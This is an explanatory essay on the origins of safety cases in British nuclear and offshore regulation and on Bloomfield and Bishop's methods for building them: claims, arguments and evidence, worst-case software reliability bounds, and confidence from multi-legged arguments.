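# Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop on the origins and evolution of safety cases

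## How British regulation produced the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform has to write one and submit it to a regulator, and similar duties now cover railways, military systems and tall residential buildings. A similar document about another critical property, such as security or reliability, is called an assurance case.

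The customary definition of a safety case comes from *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995), which describes it as a set of documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. A case for a pump in one chemical plant therefore doesn't automatically hold for the same pump in another. The Ministry of Defence later reversed the emphasis by defining a safety case as a structured argument supported by evidence.

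Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop did this work at Adelard, a London consultancy that has worked on safety, security and resilience since 1987, according to Bloomfield's *Security Informed Safety* (2019). Bloomfield is one of Adelard's founders and also a professor at City, University of London (Safety Critical Systems Club, *Safety Cases*, seminar page, 2023). By 2023 Adelard had become part of NCC Group. The two men set out their method in the 1995 paper and, more fully, in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). They looked back on the whole field twelve years later.

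In their retrospective, *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) are open about their stake in the subject. Their company, Adelard, drafted the safety case requirements in the British defence standards. It also wrote what was then the only manual for developing safety cases, and it sells ASCE, a software tool for building and maintaining them. Their part in this history and their income from safety cases are good reasons to check their account against others.

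### Goals and rules

Safety cases belong to goal-based regulation. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), which Bloomfield and Bishop wrote with two staff of the Civil Aviation Authority, uses the example of a cliff to explain how this differs from prescriptive regulation. A prescriptive law would require the landowner to put a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based law would require the landowner to stop people falling off but leave the means open.

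An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. The goal is harder to check, because the landowner might choose a fence, a hedge or a closed footpath, and somebody then has to judge whether it works. The landowner therefore owes the inspector an explanation, with evidence, and for a complicated installation that explanation is the safety case. (Why one might prefer goals, especially for new technology, is a separate argument that Bloomfield and Bishop make at length.)

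Goal-setting and prescriptive regulation overlap in practice. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official, points out in *Safety Cases* (2002) that goal-setting is old. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely without specifying how, and that wording restated law from the early 1900s. Many people credited the detailed, prescriptive power press regulations of 1965 with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson suspects that active inspectors deserve part of the credit. Under a safety case regime, the operator in effect writes its own prescription, because once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence by running the plant in any other way.

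British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Parliament put reasonable practicability into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 without formally defining it, and the courts supplied the meaning. Barrell, then head of the government's offshore safety division, summarises it in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). An operator may leave out a precaution if the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of taking it are so disproportionate to the risk that nobody could reasonably demand it, but the burden of proof is on the operator, not the inspector.

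### From Windscale to Grenfell Tower

The British safety case began in the nuclear industry. In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. Parliament responded with the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. According to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the new law covered civilian power stations but not Windscale or the other sites of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

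Operators now needed a licence. According to Wilkinson, one of the standard conditions of a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, describes the early nuclear cases as essentially narratives about the design and the reasons for it.

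A dispute in the early 1970s moved the document to an earlier stage of a project. An inspector disliked the boiler design for a new reactor at Hartlepool, and the inspectorate stopped construction. Redesign and modification took nearly 18 months and cost the state electricity utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, a great deal of money. The utility worried that inspectors would keep demanding changes to half-built reactors, and according to NEI Magazine, that worry led to the preliminary safety report before construction. The practice of arguing safety early therefore came partly from a developer's wish for predictability. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant can obtain a site licence without a pre-construction safety report but still needs one to justify starting any construction that affects nuclear safety.

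Outside the nuclear industry, the change began with a committee under Lord Robens, which reported to the government on health and safety law in 1972. The law then consisted of about two centuries of specific rules, most of them reactions to specific events. No disaster had prompted the review, as Wilkinson and Rushby both note. Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, that regulations should set goals, and that precautions should be in proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974 and created a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

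In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough and killed 28 people. The HSE convened experts and drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before the rules could take effect, a 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding area. The European Community then issued a directive that drew heavily on the British drafts, and Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH). Manufacturers had to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, installation and management system, the major accidents that could happen, and the measures against them.

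CIMAH applied only onshore. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people, the kind of rules that Robens had criticised sixteen years earlier still governed offshore safety. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990, and the government immediately accepted all 106 of its recommendations, the central ones of which concerned safety cases.

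Barrell describes two ways in which Cullen's version went further than CIMAH. A CIMAH report only had to give information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. The regulator also had to formally accept the case. Barrell thought the second requirement followed from the first, since it would make little sense to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. Judging these demonstrations required more staff, and the offshore division grew from about 100 people to 226 in its first year and aimed for 400 by 1994.

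Some of the benefit came from preparing the safety case, before any inspector read it. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator, while preparing its safety case, found excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million to fix this. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. But the safety case arrived together with a new inspectorate, a much larger budget and new rules on evacuation and workforce involvement, so we can't tell from the fall how much the document itself contributed.

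The most recent large extension of the safety case is to housing. On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A review of the building regulations followed, and those responsible for higher-risk residential buildings must now maintain what Stroud, an Adelard consultant, calls "effectively a system safety case" for the building (*Assurance Cases*, slides, 2026).

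### The separate path of software

None of this dealt with computers. Reactor vessels and pipes can wear out or crack, and engineers had decades of data on such failures. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are design faults. They are present from the start and cause a failure only when some input triggers them. A narrative about good engineering is only weak evidence that none remain.

The first response was guidance on good practice. From the late 1970s the European Working Group on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS), in which the nuclear industry was prominent, wrote guidelines that went into IEC 880, a 1986 international standard for nuclear software. Bishop edited the group's 1990 book on safety techniques. In Britain, a government working group took up safety-related software in 1988. No software disaster comparable to Piper Alpha had prompted the work, which the group attributed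 to "a desire to anticipate and forestall hazards" rather than alarm at any present danger.

In the late 1970s Britain was considering a switch from its own gas-cooled reactor design to the American pressurised water reactor, which relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit a computer system into it. In response, they developed the structured safety case, which had to contain an explicit argument for why the evidence showed that the safety goals were met. Bloomfield and Bishop trace their own work to the same episode, the public inquiry into the proposed reactor at Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry also scrutinised the inspectorate, whose chief inspector later said that having to explain its decisions had considerably improved how it made them.

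In 1989, a minister told Parliament that Sizewell B would have a computer-based primary protection system against all faults and a second system, without computers, against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). By October 1991, the government's position was that the inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case for it (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The British Computer Society was still uneasy and sent an open letter with suggestions. The inspectorate replied that it was already addressing every safety issue the letter raised (Hansard, 1993).

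Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence had found defects in some of its operational systems and was also losing scientific staff. In 1989 it issued a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, which required mathematical proof that critical software met its specification, as well as statistical testing. These requirements were strict and expensive to meet, and one way to avoid them was to classify a system as not safety-critical. Partly for that reason, the ministry added a broader standard for whole systems, Defence Standard 00-56, in 1991.

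Industry objected to the interim 00-55. The full version of 1997 still included proof and statistical testing, but it gave developers some freedom in how they justified their software, provided they set out the justification in a software safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop, whose own firm drafted these requirements, call it the first standard to require such a case explicitly. The nuclear inspectorate was already insisting on a safety case for the Sizewell B software six years earlier, but 00-55 put the demand into a published standard that applied to any supplier of safety-critical defence software. In 2004 the ministry merged 00-55 into a reissued 00-56.

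The international standard IEC 61508, whose development the HSE led through the 1990s, covers electronic safety systems across many industries and became far more widely recognised than the defence standards. Bloomfield and Bishop criticise it for not requiring a safety case and for how it uses safety integrity levels, its grades of required reliability. They add that its software guidance was essentially an extension of the old EWICS techniques, from the book Bishop had edited. It's a little strange that the HSE led work on a standard that didn't require safety cases while it was enforcing them on Britain's offshore oil platforms.

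### Nuclear industry or Piper Alpha?

People at Adelard disagree about where the safety case came from. Bishop and Bloomfield wrote in 1995 that the concept grew out of work in the nuclear industry. Stroud, on a slide headed "Origin of safety cases", says the original concept followed Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha.

Stroud's account does not fit the dates. Wilkinson and Rushby both say that nuclear operators were writing safety cases decades before 1988, and *Safety Cases*, by the University of York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also places the roots of the practice in the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Rushby is not a fully independent source, since he thanks Bloomfield for information on the history and has more recently worked with him. But Wilkinson approached the subject from offshore regulation and York developed the rival notation to Adelard's, so neither had an obvious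 reason to repeat Adelard's version. Stroud's preceding slide is also hard to reconcile with the Cullen story. Citing James Inge's 2007 history, *The safety case, its development and use in the United Kingdom*, it traces safety cases to the need to justify safety under the 1974 Act, sixteen years before Cullen reported.

The Piper Alpha version is still partly right. In Wilkinson's words, Cullen considered an existing idea and endorsed it, and the regime that followed required an entire industry to demonstrate safety and obtain formal acceptance, neither of which had been compulsory before. Most engineers outside the nuclear sector probably met the safety case in that form. The explicit argument that Bloomfield and Bishop later formalised came instead from the attempt to license a computer at Sizewell B, which was under way years before Piper Alpha exploded.

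## How a safety case is built from claims, arguments and evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield described their method three times in four years. The 1995 paper came from SHIP, a European Union project on major industrial hazards. The 1998 paper added advice on how to manage a safety case throughout a real project. That same year, they and two co-authors turned the method into a handbook, the Adelard Safety Case Development manual (ASCAD).

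In their retrospective, Bloomfield and Bishop credit ASCAD with the usual definition of a safety case, but the same words already appear in the 1995 paper. The web page for Adelard's *ASCAD Manual* has a slightly different version, in which the argument must be "demonstrable" rather than "convincing" and the system must be safe "over its lifetime".

### Claims, evidence and arguments

Bishop and Bloomfield defined four elements of a safety case in 1995. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is whatever the reasoning starts from. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and an inference rule justifies its steps. The rule might be a law of logic, a statistical formula or an agreed criterion for acceptance.

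Evidence can be an established fact, an assumption or a sub-claim, which is a claim supported by a lower-level argument. Suppose the top claim is that a reactor will shut down whenever its coolant overheats. One piece of evidence is that the temperature sensors are accurate to within a degree. The engineer responsible for the sensors treats that as a claim and needs calibration tests to support it. A large case is therefore a tree of smaller ones, and a reader can follow the main argument without first reading every test report.

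Early in a project, some sub-claims are only design targets. Engineers replace them with facts as they build and test the parts. If a part misses its target, they can trace the effect upwards through the claims that depend on it.

The authors distinguish three types of argument:

- A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a conclusion that is either true or false. It might show that a chemical plant never holds enough of two substances to form an explosive mass.
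- A probabilistic argument combines numbers, such as the failure rates of components, into an estimate of the chance of a dangerous failure.
- A qualitative argument appeals to something only indirectly linked to the system's behaviour, such as compliance with a standard or the experience of the staff.

Most real cases mix the three types. The 1995 paper proposed that each argument should use only one type, and that engineers should convert any result of another type before using it. For example, a deterministic argument might show that a plant is safe provided at least two feed pumps are always available. A separate calculation gives the chance that fewer than two will be available. If that chance is one in a thousand per year, the top claim becomes that the plant has a 0.999 probability of operating safely for a year.

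In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones, all else being equal. But a proof applies only to a model of the system, so the 1995 paper suggests also checking the model's assumptions explicitly and having the proof checked independently.

A claim that "the system is safe" is too broad to argue for directly. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield broke it down into claims about separate attributes, such as accuracy, response time, reliability and security. The attributes that matter depend on how the system is used. A program that engineers run at their desks to calculate stresses in a structure has to be accurate, but whether it takes a second or an hour doesn't affect safety.

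### Treating a plant like a program

Plants contain design faults as well as parts that wear out. In SHIP, Bishop and Bloomfield reasoned that methods developed for software, where every fault is a design fault, might therefore work for a whole plant.

Bloomfield and Bishop borrowed the standard explanation of why software fails. How often a program fails depends on how many faults it has, which inputs trigger each fault, and how often those inputs occur. A fault that no real input triggers doesn't affect reliability. The same program can therefore work well in one plant and badly in another.

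Their model of failure has five states:

- **Perfect:** the system has no faults.
- **OK:** the system has a fault but works normally, because nothing has triggered it.
- **Erroneous:** something has triggered the fault, and the system has departed from what its designers intended.
- **Safe:** the system has failed harmlessly, for example by shutting down.
- **Dangerous:** the system has failed in a way that could cause an accident.

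A system can also move back towards safety. The next calculation may overwrite an erroneous value, which returns the system to the OK state. Engineers can return it to the perfect state by removing the last fault.

Bloomfield and Bishop describe three main strategies for a safety case, each aimed at different transitions between these states. The first is to remove faults, so that the system is more likely to be perfect and less likely to become erroneous. Bishop and two colleagues had tried an extreme form of this on the specification of a boiler control system. They modelled the boiler mathematically and showed that the control design kept the water level within its limits, provided that the components failed only in certain ways. They could then estimate the dangerous failure rate from the chance that components would fail in some other way. However, they had no second argument to rely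 on if one of the assumptions was wrong, and the 1995 paper concludes that such a boiler should ideally also have an independent safety system.

The second strategy is to contain failures, so that a system that makes an error recovers or fails safely. Suppose tests show that errors occur at most once in 1,000 hours and that the design turns 99 per cent of them into harmless shutdowns. Dangerous failures then occur at most once in 100,000 hours, however many faults the program contains. Bishop later designed a computer for this purpose that could check its calculations by running them backwards to see whether it arrived at its original inputs. According to Adelard's summary of his 1997 paper, more than 99.998 per cent of random data corruptions led to a safe outcome in trials, but the program ran about ten times slower than a conventional one. The summary includes an argument that the figure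 could be similar for design faults, but no test results for them.

The third strategy treats the system as a black box and estimates its dangerous failure rate from long tests or past use. This requires a great deal of operation under realistic conditions.

### A pressure vessel and two controllers

Bishop and Bloomfield tested their model outside software by applying it to an existing safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel, the steel container around a reactor's core. They found that the case's arguments fitted the model's transitions.

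| Transition | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound to faulty | Cracks grow through ageing or an abnormal event | Sound design and manufacture, tests before service, inspections in service |
| Faulty to erroneous | A crack grows until the vessel leaks | Periodic inspection |
| Erroneous to safe | The reactor shuts down before the vessel fails | Leak detectors trigger the shutdown |
| Erroneous to dangerous | The vessel fails catastrophically | None listed: "judged incredible" |

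The judgement in the last row rests on two sub-claims. The first is that a fast fracture, in which a crack spreads suddenly, is impossible, and the second is that a leak will always give warning before the vessel bursts. A large body of evidence from metallurgy and fracture mechanics supports both. The authors add that the case can survive an error, because either crack inspection or leak detection should be enough to keep the reactor safe.

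That seems too generous, because both protections work only if cracks grow slowly. A fast fracture could break the vessel between inspections and before any leak set off the detectors. The case also included a separate argument from experience, that similar vessels had achieved the required reliability and that the design avoided all known flaws. This argument gives better protection against a mistake about fracture.

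The authors also examined fault records for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory equipment. The makers of one small controller sold thousands of units a year and corrected the faults that customers reported. They had no faults to fix in the second year after release. They had to make more fixes in later years, and the authors suspected that new features had introduced new faults. The authors suggested that the design might be "effectively perfect" after a year of fixes.

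A large, complex controller showed no such improvement, and its number of fixes changed little from year to year. The authors thought that its makers had sold fewer units, so faults emerged more slowly. They also thought that the design probably contained more faults to begin with and that new features kept adding others. Two products are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that years of use are weak evidence unless the safety case also covers how many units were in use and how much the design changed.

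### A worst-case failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield next tried to calculate how fast use and repair make a program more reliable. Existing methods extrapolated from past failures, which worked reasonably well over short periods but not over periods many times longer than the record. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996), they instead worked out the worst failure rate one should expect, given only the number of faults at the start and the time in use. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate the derivation, which needs four assumptions:

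- Engineers find and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.
- Correcting one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.
- Each fault has a constant failure rate, which means that the pattern of inputs stays the same.
- No two faults cause a failure on the same input, so the program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its faults.

Take a single fault that causes λ failures per hour on average. The chance that it goes T hours without causing any failure is e^(−λT), where e is the constant 2.718. If it does cause a failure, engineers remove it and its rate drops to zero. Its expected failure rate after T hours is therefore

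λ × e^(−λT)

This is low when λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault by then. It is also low when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and putting that value back into the formula gives 1/(eT). Whatever a fault's true rate, its expected contribution after T hours can't be higher than this. For N faults, the expected failure rate of the whole program is at most

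N / (eT)

For a program with 10 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 10 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00037 failures per hour, which is about one failure every 2,700 hours. Doubling the hours of use halves the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in some safety systems only 3 to 10 per cent of faults were dangerous. If just one of the ten faults is dangerous, the bound on dangerous failures is 0.000037 per hour.

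The bound applies to an average, so an individual program can fail more often. A single fault with the worst possible rate has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the T hours, and if it does, the program's failure rate is 2.7 times the bound. Imperfect repair also raises the bound, which triples if engineers need three failures to track down each fault.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows N, the number of faults in a program. Engineers have to estimate it from the program's size, records of its development or how much of the code their tests have exercised. If more than N faults turn up, the bound is invalid, and the authors had no standard way of revising it. The assumptions would also have failed for the large controller, because its makers kept adding features and probably faults.

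According to the 1996 paper, the bound appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because a very loose upper bound would also agree with the data. The bound isn't always the most pessimistic method. A formula by Littlewood and Strigini uses only the length of the latest failure-free run, and gives a program a 50 per cent chance of lasting as long again without failure. A fuller version of Bishop and Bloomfield's theory gives at least 75 per cent if the program started with one fault, but only 24 per cent if it started with five. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later found a less pessimistic bound by assuming a particular spread of failure rates among the faults.

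Even one fault is a serious problem when the reliability target is very demanding. A target of one failure in a billion hours could require up to 370 million hours of prior use, or about 42,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies could accumulate those hours in just over four years, provided that engineers corrected each fault in every copy as soon as it caused one copy to fail.

### Building the case alongside the design

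A safety case can cost more than the system it covers. Bishop and Bloomfield opened their 1998 paper with the computer-based protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

They blamed many such problems on treating the safety case as a "bolt-on" accessory, which engineers often wrote after they had built the system. By then, the evidence might be expensive to obtain or the design hard to argue for. The paper recommends developing the safety case alongside the design from the start.

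The safety case should also have layers that match the system's. The top layer has a target for the whole plant, such as a maximum accident rate. Engineers turn this into targets for the safety systems, then for each computer, and finally for its hardware and software. Each layer has its own safety case, whose claims serve as evidence in the case above. A customer's contract can require a subcontractor to deliver the lower-level case along with the equipment.

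Reviewers must be able to trace each broad requirement to specific design features. In the paper's example, a requirement for security leads to encryption, passwords and an isolated network, while a requirement for hardware availability leads to self-diagnosis and duplicate channels that vote on the result.

Bloomfield and Bishop call their approach to cost "design for assessment". Engineers sketch a preliminary safety case for each candidate design and ask whether its arguments would be credible and what they would cost, including the cost of maintaining the case for the life of the system. They may reject a design that is cheap to build because its safety would be too expensive to justify. The rules of thumb are to keep the design simple, avoid novelty and make sure that the evidence is readily available. The advice against novelty is a little awkward for supporters of goal-based regulation,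 who promote it partly because it gives developers freedom to try something new, since developers must still pay for the evidence even when a regulator permits an unfamiliar design.

The case continues to change after approval. A regulator may accept a system conditionally while some assumptions are plausible but unverified, and the operator then has to monitor them while the system is in service.

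Darlington shows how much a late assessment can cost, but not how much Bishop and Bloomfield's approach would have saved, and the paper doesn't compare projects that used their approach with projects assessed late. Other specialists saw the same problem. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, at the University of York, gave similar advice in *Safety Case Development*. When they studied industrial safety cases, they invariably had to add notes and cross-references to find the argument, though it was often convincing once they had found it. In 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* still warned that safety cases which play no active part in development are likely to become "shelf-ware", written after the fact and prone to confirmation bias.

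ASCAD brought this material together for practitioners. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, it included the worst-case bound, field experience from a range of projects, lessons from the pressure vessel cases and the backwards-running computer. It covers off-the-shelf software and also explains how to write a case for a system that already exists, despite the advice to start early. Adelard now provides it free to individuals.

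### Toulmin, York and Adelard

Adelard calls its way of setting out a case Claims-Argument-Evidence, or CAE. It closely resembles a model of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor description of how people justify conclusions in practice. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern* lists the six parts of his model as claim, data, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal.

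For example, the claim might be that the pressure vessel will not burst, and the data might be inspection results showing no large cracks. The warrant is the general principle that vessels of this kind leak before they break, which allows the step from the data to the claim. The backing is the fracture mechanics research that makes this principle credible. The qualifier states how strongly the claim holds, for example "almost certainly". The rebuttal states when the claim would fail, for example if radiation had made the steel brittle.

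Bishop and colleagues map CAE onto Toulmin's model of argument. Claims correspond to Toulmin's claims, evidence to his data, and argument to his warrant and backing combined. CAE in this form has no standard place for his qualifier, which expresses how sure the writer is, or his rebuttal, which describes what would defeat the argument.

Bloomfield and Bishop have explained the resemblance to Toulmin's work in two ways. In 2010 they wrote that they had developed their approach "somewhat independently" of Toulmin, but in the earlier paper with Guerra they called his work, together with their own experience, "the basis" of ASCAD. The older documents fit the 2010 account better. Neither the 1995 nor the 1998 paper cites Toulmin, and in 1995 Bishop and Bloomfield said that their structure drew on mathematical logic, fault trees and the Safety Argument Manager, a software tool from York. The retrospective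 presents the York research as a parallel effort, so York's influence is easy to miss there.

York's own Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the case as a diagram. In the early version that Wilson and colleagues describe, a goal is a requirement to meet, a strategy breaks it into sub-goals, and a solution is the analysis or test result that satisfies one. Other symbols record the justification for a strategy or a constraint on everything below it, such as a rule that no single failure may lead to a hazard. A goal corresponds to a claim in CAE, and a solution largely corresponds to evidence.

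GSN and CAE differ mainly in where they put the reasoning. GSN spreads it across the symbols of a diagram, while CAE uses a diagram but explains the reasoning in prose. Bloomfield and Bishop defend the prose by arguing that context and assumptions are often too rich for a picture, and that a purely graphical version would be both simplistic and verbose. York's researchers complained instead that long linear documents make the argument hard to find. Both complaints are reasonable, and Adelard's software supports both notations. GSN has been more popular. It dominated British defence work by 2010, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* calls it the most commonly used notation.

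Engineers can use either notation and still reason badly. Bloomfield and Bishop reported in 2010 that engineers usually broke down their claims very informally and seldom made the argument explicit. They could draw a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom without explaining why the evidence was good enough.

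## How much confidence a safety case can give

If the argument is mostly implicit, a regulator can't easily tell how much to trust it. In 2010, engineers often showed their confidence by colouring each item of evidence in the diagram red, amber or green. Bloomfield and Bishop objected that it wasn't clear how a lack of confidence in one item should affect the claims above it. A case with forty green items and two amber ones might be nearly certain or barely plausible, depending on where the amber items are in the argument.

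### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers usually describe a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called upon. A figure of one in a thousand expresses aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty about events, since nobody knows which demand the system will fail on. But the figure may be wrong, perhaps because the tests were unrealistic or an analyst made a mistake. Doubt about whether a claim is true is epistemic uncertainty, which Bloomfield and Bishop also express as a probability. A safety case might, for example, give 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand.

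More testing reduces this doubt only up to a point. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) consider a system that handles about 4,600 test demands without failing. If the test demands are representative of real ones and statistically independent, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand.

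Suppose the engineers are only 99 per cent sure of those assumptions, and pessimistically treat the claim as false if the assumptions are false. Their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. However many more tests of the same kind they run, the doubt won't fall below 1 per cent, because those tests can't show that they are the right kind of test.

### Argument legs

The usual remedy is to add a second argument for the same claim, based on different evidence. Engineers call each argument a leg. One leg might be a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and the other might be a long run of tests.

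The safety case for the Sizewell B protection software had two legs. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, such arguments combine indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, with direct evaluation of the finished system. British nuclear regulators still ask for both legs. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, describes the first, "production excellence", as a demonstration of excellence in every aspect of production, from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second, "independent confidence building measures", requires independent assessment of the software with techniques different from those used in production. EDF Energy (2012) adopted both legs in a pre-construction safety report and included statistical testing.

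Pairing the two legs makes sense because a careful team can still produce faulty software, and an outside assessor may notice what the team missed. But if both groups check the software against the same specification, a mistake in it can undermine both legs.

### Why two 10 per cent doubts don't leave 1 per cent

Bloomfield and Bishop warn that the doubts left by two legs of an argument can be multiplied only if the legs fail independently. In their example, each leg leaves 10 per cent doubt about a claim, and multiplying the doubts would leave only 1 per cent.

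The chance that both legs are wrong is the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, a measure of how far they tend to go wrong together. With a correlation of ρ between the two failures, this is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.09

where 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of each leg's failure. As an illustration, let ρ be 0.3 (Bloomfield and Bishop give no figure). The remaining doubt is then 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent. A modest correlation has made it almost four times as large as the simple multiplication suggests.

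There is good reason to expect some correlation. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real operation, they have learned that they understood the system less well than they thought, so they should also worry about whether they wrote the specification correctly.

Bloomfield and Littlewood give an example of an argument with two legs, each with a 10 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if a leg's assumption is true, its evidence leaves 10 per cent doubt. One leg alone therefore gives 81 per cent confidence. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both assumptions are false, adding the second leg raises confidence only to 85.5 per cent.

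This result is deliberately pessimistic because two sound legs get no more credit than one. Under this rule, confidence rises only to 89.1 per cent even when the legs' assumptions are independent. If engineers treat the claim as certain whenever both legs are sound, confidence rises to 97.2 per cent. The authors think this may be unrealistically optimistic, so the right figure probably lies in a fairly wide range.

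In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model of a testing leg and a proof leg, using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain facts with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The testing leg depends on an oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct, and the proof leg depends on the specification. The model can include an expert's belief that errors in the oracle and the specification tend to occur together.

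In one plausible example, each leg alone left 12 per cent doubt and the two together left 4.5 per cent. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4 per cent. In another example, adding good news made matters worse:

| Evidence | Confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
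| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example thinks the software is very unlikely to be perfect. Imperfect software almost never passes the proof against a correct specification, but the model includes the pessimistic assumption that any software passes against an incorrect one. A successful proof is therefore a reason to suspect the specification, and adding one to the tests raises the expert's doubt about the specification from about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent.

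Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers behind this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Still, the example disproves the rule that a second supportive leg can only help. A second channel in a protection system can't make the system less reliable in this way, so the analogy between diverse equipment and diverse arguments fails.

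### Turning doubt into a failure probability

A plant designer who needs a protection system to fail less than once in a thousand demands can't do much with "99 per cent confident". In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) show how to combine a claim about how often a system fails and the doubt about that claim into one number.

Suppose an expert has doubt x that the probability of failure on demand is below y, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this has two parts:

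- With probability 1 − x, the claim is true, but only just, and the system fails with probability y.
- With probability x, the claim is false, and the system fails on every demand.

The chance of failure on a randomly selected demand is therefore at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the doubt is 0.01 and the claimed failure probability is 0.001, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. An expert who is 99 per cent confident in one failure per thousand demands can therefore guarantee only about one failure per 91 demands, and nearly all of that failure probability comes from the doubt.

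Assessors sometimes deal with this by arguing for a system ten times better than they need. By the paper's calculation, an expert must be 99.91 per cent confident in a claim of one in ten thousand to support an overall figure of one in a thousand. An overall figure of one in 100,000 would require confidence above 99.999 per cent, and the authors doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did.

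The bound is high because it assumes that a system that misses its target fails every time. If the expert could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the worst failure probability in the example would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the bound would drop from 0.011 to about 0.002. But the expert would then have to defend that extra assumption, which the authors expect to be harder.

Doubt also matters under less extreme assumptions. The paper describes an experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety system in four rounds, receiving more information and finally discussing their views. Three of them strongly doubted the system. The others were about 90 per cent confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, yet the average implied by their judgements was about 0.01, because they gave some weight to much higher values. The experiment was small, and the paper uses it mainly to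 show that experts could plausibly hold such lopsided beliefs.

An advisory study of nuclear software, in which two of the paper's authors took part, recommended a companion to the ALARP principle, called ACARP. It would also require developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Regulators had not adopted it by 2007. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop thought the probability work could eventually support such a principle, but nobody had yet shown that it was practical on real safety cases.

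### Splitting a claim without leaving gaps

These calculations are of little use if the argument itself has a hole in it. When engineers split a claim into sub-claims, they need to know that the sub-claims together really establish it. Adelard studied a large number of existing safety cases for the nuclear industry and found that engineers used only a few ways of splitting claims. Bloomfield and Bishop list seven:

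- **Architecture:** split a component into smaller components.
- **Function:** split a component into its functions.
- **Attributes:** split a property into several narrower ones.
- **Infinite set:** prove a starting case and extend it step by step, for example over time.
- **Completeness:** cover the full set of risks or requirements.
- **Monotonicity:** show that a new system only improves on the old one.
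- **Concretion:** replace a vague statement with a precise one.

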